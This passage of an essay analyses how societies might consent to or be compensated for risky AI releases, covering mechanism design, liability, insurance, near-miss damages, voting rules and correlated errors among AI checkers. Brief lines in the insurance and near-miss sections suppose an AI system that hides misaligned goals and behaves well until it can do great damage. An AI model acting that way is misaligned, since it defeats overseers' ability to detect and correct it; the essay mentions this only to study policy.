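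A theoretical objection, made in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004), is that these schemes work only if a person's beliefs about others reveal that person's own stakes. Two hospital managers might read the same reports and expect the same number of attacks, though one has old software and the other has new. They would place identical bets on what other people will report, so no bet can distinguish them, and the one with new software can safely claim to be in danger. Neeman proved that when people can share beliefs but differ in stakes, the probability of voluntary agreement on a public good again falls to zero as the group grows.

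Neeman's objection fits AI well. People largely share the same evidence about a model's abilities, but outsiders can't easily check the things that determine how much an attack would harm a particular person.

### Selling access to pay for the risk

Cable television and databases are also goods that many people can use at once, but private companies can supply them because they can shut out anyone who doesn't pay. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2002) shows that exclusion changes the result for large groups, because a fixed fee then comes close to the best possible scheme. The supplier provides the good if the fees cover its cost, and only people who pay may use it. Nobody gains by lying, since a person who claims not to value the good goes without it.

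AI developers already sell access in this way. Suppose all the gains in the example come from using the model. The developer could pay everyone 2 and charge 1 for access, which would recover 0.9 per person and leave a net payment of 1.1 per person. This is much less than 2, but still more than five times the true losses. In practice, some of the gains also reach people who never buy access, such as customers of a bank whose software becomes safer, and the developer can't charge for those gains.

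Developers can't exclude anyone from the risk of an AI release. If a developer refuses to sell a model to a water company, people who have bought the model can still use it to attack the company. In Norman's model, people who stay out are no worse off than before, whereas people who stay out of an AI release still bear the risk.

### Ten delegates instead of a thousand people

Small groups agree more easily, so replacing the public with a few representatives makes unanimity more likely. If each of ten delegates independently refuses 1% of the time, all ten agree about 90% of the time.

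Bargaining can fail even between two people. In another of Neeman's examples, two people each value a public good at either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The good costs 0.8, so it is worth having whenever at least one of them values it at 1. But each hopes the other will pay. When only one of them values the good, the best voluntary scheme provides it just three-quarters of the time.

Delegates reach unanimity more easily because each can overrule a minority of the people they represent. Suppose each of ten delegates on a council speaks for 100 people, of whom 90 gain 1 each and 10 lose 2 each. Each delegate adds these up, finds a net gain of 70, and votes yes without asking for payment. The council is then unanimous, although 100 of the people it represents lose and get no compensation.

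If instead all 100 losers live in one bloc, their delegate faces a loss of 200 and will veto. The other nine blocs together gain 900, so a deal is possible. The loss is also far easier to verify than a thousand private claims, though the delegate may still demand much more than 200. Among replies to Mailath and Postlewaite, small councils are the easiest to put into practice for AI, and they protect people best when the danger falls on whole countries rather than scattered minorities within them.

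Dropping the veto removes the problem more directly. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (2024) describes free-riding as "at bottom, a participation problem" and studies majority rule in which nobody may opt out. In the example, an ordinary vote would approve the release by nine to one at no cost to the developer. The losers would then bear the external cost that a veto was supposed to prevent, unless the law gave them another claim, such as damages after an attack.

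### How a veto can improve the offer

So far the terms of the release have been fixed, and the developer could only offer money to win consent. In practice, a developer that expects a refusal can improve its proposal with stronger safeguards or narrower access. Bond and Eraslan (2007), in *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals*, show that unanimity can then be the better rule.

In their example, the owner of a firm in debt offers the creditors a share of its future cash flow, which is equally likely to be 100 or 200. If the creditors refuse, they close the firm and receive 100. If the firm stays in business, the owner gets a benefit worth 120 plus any cash left over. The owner also has an outside option, assumed here to be worth 50. Each creditor has some private evidence about the cash flow.

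| | Majority rule | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's offer | Half the cash | Three-quarters |
| Chance of acceptance | 50% | 100% |
| Creditors' average payoff | 100 | 112.5 |
| Owner's average payoff | 135 | 157.5 |

With many creditors, a majority vote pools their evidence so well that they act almost as if they knew the cash flow. They accept an offer of half only when the cash flow is 200, and the owner would rather risk rejection than give everything away. Under unanimity, the offer has to satisfy even the most pessimistic creditor, who sees a one-in-three chance of 200 and so expects about 133. An offer of three-quarters is worth about 100 to that creditor, which is just enough for them to accept. The firm then always survives, so both sides do better than under majority rule.

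The result depends on the owner's outside option. If it is worth less than 20, the owner is desperate enough to offer everything under majority rule, and the creditors prefer that rule. If it is worth more than 95, the owner prefers majority rule, although the creditors still gain from unanimity.

Unanimity can also weaken the voters' bargaining position. In an example from *Bargaining collectively* (Bond and Eraslan, 2006), the cash flow is either 150 or 200, and the owner gets nothing if the firm closes. A majority can then expect an offer of two-thirds, which is worth at least 100 in either case. Under unanimity, if the most pessimistic creditor again sees a one-in-three chance of 200, the creditors would accept 60%, and their average payoff falls from about 117 to 105. The pessimist accepts because the offer seems to be worth 100 on average, so the group sometimes takes a deal worth only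 90, which a majority would have turned down.

The creditors want nearly the same thing and disagree mainly about the facts, so they can reach agreement even in a large group, unlike the participants in Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem. Bond and Eraslan's simulations suggest that groups of ten often behave much like very large ones, so the argument could apply to a council of ten blocs facing a shared danger. If the blocs differ mainly in how likely they think an attack is, a veto may push the developer to add safeguards until the most worried bloc is satisfied. Like the owner with a good outside option, a developer that can profit from keeping the model for its own use has little reason to offer more than the minimum under majority rule. But if one bloc has far weaker hospitals than the others, it bases its veto on a claim about its own losses, and the developer again has to decide whether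 to believe that claim.

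## Compensation in place of consent

Holdouts can no longer block a release if the law lets the developer proceed by paying a price that someone else sets. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, gave lawyers the standard terms for this choice between consent and compensation. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a right must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy the right if they pay a price set by a court or agency. An inalienability rule forbids the holder to sell the right. In these terms, a unanimity rule protects every affected party with a property rule, and a compensation scheme does so with a liability rule.

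Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town of 100,000 people that wants to turn 1,000 private parcels of land into a park. Each owner values a parcel at $8,000 and each citizen would pay $100 for the park, so the land is worth $8 million to the owners and $10 million to the town. But if enough owners hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, the park never opens. The town gets the park if the state instead buys each parcel for $8,000 and taxes each citizen $80.

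An owner who loves the land and would refuse anything under $12,000 also gets $8,000, because nobody can tell whether such an owner is attached to the land or bluffing. Calabresi and Melamed accept such errors so that things can get done. Accident law involves the same compromise. Drivers can't negotiate in advance with everyone they might hit, so they pay afterwards.

Some harms call for a ban rather than compensation. When pollution hurts so many neighbours that no polluter would ever pay the assessed price, Calabresi and Melamed think it wasteful to set up a system for assessing it. They also favour a ban for some harms that nobody can value objectively. Both arguments could apply to releasing an AI capability that might kill millions of people.

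### When paying is not enough

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why the law should forbid any harmful act if the person who commits it fully compensates the victim, and why it should ever allow one without the victim's prior consent.

Full compensation leaves the victim as well off as before, so the person who acts keeps the whole net gain. In the earlier example, where a release earns a developer 100 and costs a hospital 60, full compensation is 60, but a hospital that could refuse might have bargained for up to 100. Nozick thought the best way to find the price the parties would have agreed on was to have them negotiate it.

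Nozick also objected that paying people for an injury doesn't make up for their fear of it. Suppose a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. Even if $2,000 fully made up for a broken arm, you would spend the month anxious, and if he never came you would get nothing for your anxiety. Few people would be anxious about temporarily losing their car on the same terms. Nozick concluded that a society may forbid acts that people would fear even if they were sure of being paid.

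For acts that only might cause harm, he listed three possible rules:

- The law forbids the act, even if it turns out to harm nobody.
- The law allows the act if the person responsible pays everyone who is actually harmed.
- The law allows the act if the person responsible pays everyone exposed to the risk, harmed or not.

Nozick thought that paying everyone exposed to a risk would be fairest but enormously cumbersome. Paying only those harmed is much easier to run, but someone who dies can't collect. His partial solution was to let people sell their claim in advance. If the compensation for a death is $1 million and the chance of death is 0.1%, a company could pay the person up to $1,000 today for the right to collect. For a disaster on the scale of a whole country, this works only if both the company and the developer survive to settle the claim.

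Nozick also considered a suggestion by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, since each gains the freedom to do the same. This describes driving fairly well but not AI, where a few companies impose a risk on billions of people who impose nothing similar in return.

Nozick could not find a principled line between risks small enough to impose and risks that violate someone's rights, but he was clearer about what a society owes the people it restrains. If it stops someone with epilepsy from driving, it should compensate them for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. It owes nothing to a manufacturer that is barred from using a dangerous process but has other profitable ones. A developer that is barred from releasing one model but can still sell its others resembles the manufacturer. On this view, the public would not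 have to pay for its own safety, unlike the factory's neighbours in Buchanan and Tullock's smoke example.

### Paying everyone before a release

Economists price small risks of death using the value of a statistical life. If 1,000 people each accept $1,000 to bear a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, on average one of them dies and the group receives $1 million in total, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million.

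At that value, a release with a 0.1% risk of killing each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost the developer $1,000 per person, or $8.2 trillion. This is about 7% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. A 1% risk would cost $82 trillion, or about two-thirds of annual output. American regulators use values above $10 million, at which even the 0.1% risk would cost more than $82 trillion.

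Compensation has to come from what the release produces, since paying everyone in the world doesn't itself create anything for them to buy. A model that permanently raised economic growth might cover $8.2 trillion. But that figure is calculated by multiplying a price for small risks by the size of the risk, which is inaccurate when the risk is large.

Suppose someone's present life is worth 90 on a scale where death is worth 0 and the best life money could buy is worth 100. Accepting a 10% risk of death in return for unlimited money would be worth at most 0.9 × 100 = 90, no more than their present life, so no payment could make it attractive. If the value of extra money declines smoothly, one formula that fits these figures gives a minimum payment of $1 million × *p*/(1 − 10*p*) for a risk *p* below 10%.

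| Risk of death | Payment by simple multiplication | Payment the person would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,010 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $11,111 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 9% | $90,000 | $900,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | No sum is enough |

The exact figures depend on the formula, but under any of them simple multiplication is nearly right for a one-in-a-thousand risk and useless for a one-in-ten risk. People also differ in how large a risk they would accept for money. If one person in a thousand would refuse a 0.1% risk at any price, that is 8.2 million people. A unanimity rule lets each of them block the release, whereas a liability rule pays each of them $1,000 and exposes them to the risk anyway.

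Simple multiplication also ignores whether people would die separately or together. A 0.1% risk for everyone could mean about 8.2 million scattered deaths or a one-in-a-thousand chance that nobody survives. Compensation would total $8.2 trillion in both cases, although extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and they would receive none of the money.

A scheme that pays people what they would accept is also cheapest where people are poorest. Someone earning $1,000 a year might accept a risk for $50 that an American would refuse for $10,000. The developer would then have a reason to expose poor countries first. Their agreement would be fair only if the poverty behind it was fair, which was Wicksell's worry about starting points.

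### Paying after the harm

If developers compensate people only after harm occurs, they pay nothing when a release goes well, and they avoid the trouble of paying billions of people who are never harmed. In theory this also makes developers careful, because they expect to pay for any harm they cause, though they can't pay more than they own.

If a developer with $500 billion in assets causes $10 trillion of harm, it loses everything and its victims recover 5% of their losses. So before release, it has a financial reason to count only 5% of the expected harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard is worth $10 billion to the public but only $500 million to the developer, so the developer does better financially without it. Compensation is impossible after human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive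 it.

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court might award. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers would be judgment-proof against a $20 billion bill. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could have paid, while many start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived if investors had put in more money.

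A company that passes this test could still have only 1/500 of the money needed to cover $10 trillion. Trout also points out that when a start-up fails, its staff leave and its other main assets, such as its algorithms and brand, lose much of their value. The developer in the example might therefore have far less than $500 billion by the time its victims sued.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to buy insurance before a release, as many governments do for drivers. Commercial insurers can't cover extinction, and Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, estimates that they would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. If the developer in the example bought that much coverage, its victims would recover 5.2% of their losses instead of 5%.

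The stronger argument for insurance is that insurers can act as inspectors. They can audit a developer, charge more for riskier models, and refuse to cover a company that ignores their safety standards. If the law requires cover, a refusal stops the release, so the insurer holds a veto. Unlike most veto holders, it loses money when it wrongly approves a release, though only up to the policy limit.

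Insurance can also make things worse, because a developer that has passed its losses to someone else has less reason to avoid them. Whether inspection outweighs this effect depends partly on the market, since insurers competing for customers may charge too little for the risk. Trout therefore proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophes and encouraging a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by the companies it insures. Each developer would then lose money when another had an accident, so it would have a reason to insist on care across the industry. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with an insurer they set up to cover only themselves.

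The plan could work well for disasters costing up to about $20 billion. Trout argues that it would also help with worse ones, because many precautions against a moderate disaster also reduce the chance of an extreme one. This is plausible when the danger is a stolen model, but less so when it is a model that behaves well until it can do great damage.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power already has a compensation scheme for catastrophes. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor owners to carry insurance and limits their liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. Owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With a 5% surcharge, the two layers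 come to about $16.3 billion. Congress decides whether victims get anything beyond that.

After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences, so victims needn't prove that anyone was careless. The scheme paid quickly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, cover was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Adjusters advanced evacuated families money for living expenses. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, but the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003.

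No American accident has yet exhausted the first layer, so the rest of the scheme is untested. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, has cost the Japanese public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident in the United States would be limited to $47.8 billion. Victims might also have to wait, because each reactor's contribution is capped at $24.7 million a year and would take more than six years to pay in full. Critics call the limit a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims who relied on ordinary lawsuits might be paid later or not at all.

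*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar scheme for AI. Developers would be liable up to a limit, without proof of fault, and would have to carry insurance. The scheme would also cover events that could easily have caused a catastrophe but didn't.

The nuclear arrangement relies on many reactors sharing the bill. If five AI developers had to raise the $15 billion in the second layer, each would owe $3 billion, which the largest could afford. To cover a $10 trillion loss, each would owe $2 trillion. A Price-Anderson Act for AI could therefore compensate the victims of an attack on a few hospitals or a regional power failure, but with the present limit it would cover less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss.

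### Damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making AI developers pay for the risk of disasters that haven't happened. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Courts should therefore award punitive damages, a sum beyond the victim's own loss, when a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked such a catastrophe. In an essay for Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that reveals its misaligned goals before it can do much damage. A more cunning system might have waited and done far more harm, so making the developer pay only for the actual damage would be too lenient.

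Suppose a release has a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster and a 1% chance of a near miss. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion, but a developer with $500 billion in assets counts only $50 million of it. To make it count the other $950 million, which is 1% of $95 billion, courts would have to award $95 billion after a near miss, an amount the developer could pay.

If near misses were ten times rarer, the award would have to be $950 billion, and the developer again could not pay it. With these assets and this disaster, the method works fully only if a near miss is at least 19 times as likely as the disaster. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that the method fails in the extreme case where a catastrophe comes without warning.

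Developers might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings, instead of the catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this problem in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes basing the award on how far preventing the smaller accident would also have prevented the larger one, so that a developer would save little by preventing only the smaller one. But a court would find this hard to estimate.

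*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also objects that such awards would be unprecedented in American law, might violate the constitutional right to due process, and would give developers only a vague idea of what to fix. It proposes instead that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee that depends on the risk. In the example, the fee would be 0.01% of $10 trillion, or $1 billion, payable before the release.

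The fee seems the better remedy, because it makes the developer pay the whole expected cost without waiting for a near miss. Setting it requires estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too low would cut the fee to $100 million. But courts would need the same estimate to set punitive damages. A government can't compensate anyone after extinction either, so for that risk the fee is a tax on creating it. The tax gives developers a reason to be careful, but the people in danger receive nothing unless the government passes the money on.

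Liability in any form is also hard to enforce across borders. A foreign victim may win in court but be unable to collect because the developer owns nothing in that country. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments, but concedes that damages do little to influence governments that run AI projects themselves. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act includes a liability clause. Weil's current proposal, as Harvard College (2026) summarised it for a February talk, combines punitive damages with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

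### Sharing the profits

Affected parties could also receive a share of the profits from AI, through a public fund that owns part of the developers or a tax on their profits. Suppose developers together made $500 billion a year in profit and a fund distributed 20% of it. Each of 8.2 billion people would get about $12 a year. At that rate, it would take 82 years to pay each person $1,000, the compensation for a 0.1% risk of death at the lower value of a statistical life. Profits would have to reach $41 trillion for the fund to pay everyone $1,000 in a single year.

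A share of profits also compensates people at the wrong time. It pays when things go well and may vanish in a disaster, which is when insurance would pay. It does not make developers more careful either, because a company that keeps 80% of its profit and bears 5% of the harm will still find most of its dangerous releases worthwhile.

Profit-sharing would satisfy Wicksell in one respect, because even a family that never uses the model would gain something from its success. A dividend, combined with safeguards and insurance, could therefore help win consent to a release with a small risk.

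### Letting the losers set the terms

Some schemes combine a vote with payments. *Minority Voting and Public Project Provision* (Gersbach, 2007) proposed that a simple majority decide whether a project goes ahead, and that only those who voted against it then decide who pays. The opponents must agree unanimously on the payments, or the project fails. A legal limit on what anyone can be made to pay protects the supporters.

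Suppose five blocs vote on a release, with a payment limit of 25 per bloc. Blocs A, B and C each gain more than 25, so they vote yes even though they expect to pay the maximum. D and E vote no, and D is chosen at random to propose the payments.

| Bloc | Value of the release | Payment | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Pays 25 | +25 |
| B | 40 | Pays 25 | +15 |
| C | 30 | Pays 25 | +5 |
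| D | −10 | Receives 55 | +45 |
| E | −20 | Receives 20 | 0 |

D takes everything left over after compensating E, and nobody ends up worse off than before. Gersbach proves that no project that passes under the scheme leaves anyone worse off. However, some good projects never get started. If the release were worth only 20 to C, C would vote no for fear of having to pay 25, and the release would fail even though the five blocs together would gain 80 from it.

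The scheme protects against catastrophic risks, because a bloc that thinks no payment could make up for the danger can vote no and then reject every offer. For the gravest releases, minority voting therefore gives opponents a veto. For lesser dangers, it runs into the usual bargaining problems, which Gersbach sets aside by assuming that everyone knows everyone else's gains and losses. If 10% of the world's people voted no individually, all 820 million would have to accept the same payments.

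### Auctioning the danger

In 1986, Howard Kunreuther and Paul Kleindorfer proposed a sealed-bid auction for siting necessary facilities that nobody wants nearby, such as waste dumps. Each town bids the payment it would want for hosting the facility. The lowest bidder hosts it and receives the amount it bid. Each of the other towns pays its own bid divided by *n* − 1, where *n* is the total number of towns.

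Suppose hosting would cost four towns 40, 60, 80 and 120. Bidding too high raises what a town pays if another town is chosen, and bidding too low risks having to host for too little. A town that wants to limit its worst possible result bids three-quarters of its true cost, so the bids are 30, 45, 60 and 90. The first town hosts and receives 30, which is 10 less than its cost. The others pay 15, 20 and 30. Each town gives up a quarter of its hosting cost, and the 35 left over can go back to the towns.

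Unlike the payments governments have offered real host communities, the auction lets the towns set the price. It also gives a cautious town a reason not to exaggerate, something most bargaining schemes for AI don't do. But the lowest bid may come from the poorest town rather than the safest one, and every town has to accept the auction before knowing the result.

Governments could use such an auction to choose the site of a laboratory that tests dangerous models, if an accident there would mostly hurt people nearby. The auction wouldn't work for the release of a model that anyone can copy or reach over the internet, because paying one bloc to accept the danger would still leave the others exposed to it.

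## Voting rules when the danger is uncertain

Even if all parties want safe models released and dangerous ones stopped, they can disagree about a release because each has only a rough estimate beforehand of how dangerous the model is. In that case, there are no private interests to bargain over, and the voting rule determines whose mistakes affect the decision.

### The most optimistic estimate decides

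If any one of several developers can release a capability, it comes out as soon as one of them thinks it is safe. Even if every developer is careful, public-spirited and right on average, the one that releases it is the one with the highest estimate of its safety, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. The winner of an auction often overpays for the same reason.

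One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released them there, and in 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". The rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

The curse gets worse as more actors become able to act. Suppose an action has a true value of −1, and each actor's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor wrongly thinks the action worthwhile 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 50%, and with twenty it is 97%.

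A unanimity rule gives every member a veto. A capability can then be released only if the member with the most pessimistic estimate of the danger agrees, so good releases are blocked too often.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position avoid acting alone, for example by deferring to a majority vote. Even without a vote, each actor could require a higher estimate of a project's value before acting. If projects are worth nothing on average, and their values vary as much as the errors in the estimates do, the best cutoff is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

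Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support this advice, since dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good by acting alone. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority for other reasons. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes the historical record its main objection.

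They also leave open who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, the result may favour action, because those who thought a project was a bad idea never built the means to carry it out. A vote among frontier AI developers would have this bias, since it would exclude any company that stayed out of the field because of the danger.

### Five assessors

Suppose five assessors examine a model. Its true safety score is +1 if releasing it would do good and −1 if releasing it would do harm, and the two are equally likely. Each assessor's estimate is the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An assessor approves the release if the estimate is positive, so each is wrong 16% of the time.

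| Approvals needed | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.28% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

The best rule depends on the loss ratio, which is the loss from releasing a harmful model divided by the loss from blocking a safe one. Requiring a fourth approval reduces harmful releases by 2.83 percentage points but increases wrongful blocks by 14.99 points, so it is worthwhile if the loss ratio is above 14.99/2.83, or about 5.3. Requiring a fifth is worthwhile if the ratio is above about 149.

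Odds give a quicker way to calculate these figures. Each approval multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 5.3 (84% divided by 16%), and each refusal divides them by 5.3. Three approvals and two refusals leave odds of 5.3 to 1, four approvals and one refusal leave 149 to 1 (5.3³), and five approvals leave about 4,200 to 1.

| Loss ratio | Best rule |
|---|---|
| About 0.2 to 5.3 | Three of five |
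| 5.3 to 149 | Four of five |
| 149 to 4,200 | Unanimity |
| Above 4,200 | No release, whatever the assessors think |

Letting any one assessor release the model is the best rule only if a wrong block is more than 149 times as bad as a harmful release. It is hard to believe the ratio is that high for a model that can attack hospitals, though it may have been for some of history's dissidents.

These limits assume that half of all models are dangerous. If only one in ten is, the limits are nine times as high, and unanimity is the best rule only above about 1,340.

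If blocking a safe model would cost $1 billion and releasing a harmful one would cost $10 trillion, the loss ratio is 10,000. If half of models are also dangerous, even unanimous approval by these five people would not justify release. Better tests would help much more than a stricter vote. If the standard deviation of each assessor's error fell from 1 to 0.5, requiring four of five approvals would become the best rule, with a 0.0001% chance of releasing a harmful model and a 0.5% chance of blocking a safe one.

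Voting also discards information, because an estimate of 0.1 and an estimate of 3 each count as one approval. At a loss ratio of 10, the assessors would do better to average their estimates and release the model if the average exceeds 0.23. They would then release 0.3% of harmful models, about the same as under a four-of-five rule, but block only 4% of safe ones instead of 18%.

### Voting against your own evidence

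So far, we have assumed that each assessor votes as if nobody else were voting. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed why people who care only about getting the right result might not vote this way. They modelled juries that must be unanimous to convict, so a conviction in their model corresponds to a release here.

Suppose each assessor runs a separate test that says only "safe" or "dangerous" and is right 84% of the time, and the loss ratio is 10. Under unanimity, an assessor whose test says "dangerous" might reason as follows:

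1. My vote changes the result only if the other four approve.
2. If they are voting with their tests, four tests say "safe" and only mine says "dangerous".
3. The odds that the model is safe are then 149 to 1, and I need only 10 to 1, so I should approve.

If everyone always reasoned like this, approvals would carry no information and the argument would no longer hold. Assessors with a bad test result therefore approve about 20% of the time. Under unanimity, the panel then releases 0.35% of harmful models and blocks 49% of safe ones. Requiring only four of five approvals lowers these rates to 0.28% and 18%, and gives nobody a reason to vote against their own test.

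When the loss ratio is above 149, the third step fails and assessors vote honestly under unanimity. In this simple model, unanimity therefore works as intended in exactly the range where it was already the best rule. It backfires when a cautious government adopts it for AI models that are only moderately dangerous.

In *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, Duggan and Martinelli (1998) replaced the yes-or-no test with evidence that can vary in strength. Each voter then approves if their estimate is above a cutoff that depends on the voting rule. The table applies the paper's equation to the original five assessors at a loss ratio of 10.

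| Rule | Cutoff for approving | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.33 | 0.66% | 11% |
| Four of five | −0.15 | 0.64% | 12% |
| Unanimity | −0.69 | 0.79% | 21% |

An assessor deciding alone would approve a model only if its estimate were above 1.15, but under unanimity the same person approves a model with an estimate of −0.5. Voters relax their own standards as the rule gets stricter, which removes most of the protection the stricter rule was supposed to add. Unanimity again performs worst on both kinds of error.

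Larger panels don't necessarily fix this. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that under unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent person can rise with the size of the jury. Duggan and Martinelli proved that mistakes disappear in very large juries under every rule except unanimity. In a 1999 revision, they found that mistakes can disappear under unanimity too if a condition on the evidence fails, as it does with normally distributed errors.

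### Talking before the vote

Real juries talk before they vote, and a split jury usually leads to a mistrial, not an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added each feature to the model separately and found that either one can make honest voting rational. It also found that when jurors vote honestly, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

With yes-or-no tests, one non-binding straw vote is enough for the assessors to share everything they know. At a loss ratio of 10, they all want to release the model if at least four tests come back "safe". After the straw vote they all vote the same way, so the formal threshold no longer matters, and a unanimity rule gives the same results as a four-of-five rule (0.28% and 18%).

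An AI panel could also copy the mistrial. The developer would release the model if all five assessors approve, withhold it if all five refuse, and run more tests if the vote is split. An assessor's vote would then also matter when the other four refuse, so the assessor couldn't assume that the other tests went well.

The straw vote works only if the assessors weigh the two errors alike. Suppose four of them put the loss ratio at 10 and the fifth puts it at 1,000. The fifth will veto the release unless all five tests come back "safe". An assessor among the other four whose own test comes back "dangerous", but who expects the rest to come back "safe", then has a reason to lie in the straw vote. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) reports that Feddersen doubts unanimity encourages discussion as much as people have thought.

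Honest reports don't guarantee a good decision either. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, argue that people fail to see how two weak signs of a rare event add up to strong evidence. If one AI model in a hundred is dangerous, a single bad test result raises the probability of danger to 5%, two raise it to 22%, and three to 60%. A panel that hears three people each report a 5% risk may wrongly conclude that the risk is 5%. Laboratory experiments have tested how closely real voters follow these theoretical models.

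### When assessors share their mistakes

The least realistic assumption in the example is that the assessors' errors are independent. All five may rely on the developer's test report, or all may overlook the same kind of attack.

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, give the example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same misleading hair, so adding jurors doesn't help. They proved that as a jury grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict by majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

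Suppose half the variance of each assessor's error comes from a source all five share. Each assessor is still wrong 16% of the time, but the panel performs much worse.

| Approvals needed | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 21% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 41% |

With shared error, unanimity releases about 150 times as many harmful models as it did with independent errors. The loss ratios at which stricter rules become best also fall, to 1.8 for four of five and 6.3 for unanimity. Above 39, even unanimous approval doesn't justify a release. Shared error therefore strengthens the case for unanimity when the stakes are moderate, but makes any vote by this panel inadequate when they are very high. Adding members would help little, because even a majority of a thousand such assessors would be wrong nearly 8% of the time.

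Developers now routinely use AI models to check other models, but different models can make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Under a standard formula, nine models with that correlation provide as much information as about 2.2 independent voters (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

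Other tasks give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) split the chance that two checkers accept the same false claim into two parts, *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that each checker accepts a false claim and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. For two of the five assessors, the combined chance is 2.5% if their errors are independent, 6.0% if the correlation is 0.26, and 7.3% if it is 0.36.

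In one test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal states, joint acceptance rose slightly. More accurate checkers made a bigger difference than more varied ones. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models are more correlated, so progress in AI won't necessarily make the models on a panel more independent of each other.

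Sharing evidence discourages strategic voting, but panel members who rely on the same evidence tend to make the same errors. A panel can get most of the benefit of both sharing and independence if its members run separate tests, record their estimates privately, and only then compare results.

### When everyone agrees

If assessors may share a blind spot, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval with one dissent. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed police line-ups, assuming a 1% chance that the line-up is so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain, because a long run of agreement makes a biased line-up increasingly likely.

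Suppose the five assessors' errors are independent, except for a 1% chance that a fault in their shared equipment makes all of them approve any model. Five approvals then give odds of 42 to 1 that the model is safe, instead of 4,200 to 1. Four approvals and one refusal still give 149 to 1, because a refusal rules out the fault. At a loss ratio of 100, release requires odds above 100 to 1, so the panel should release the model if one member objects and withhold it if nobody does.

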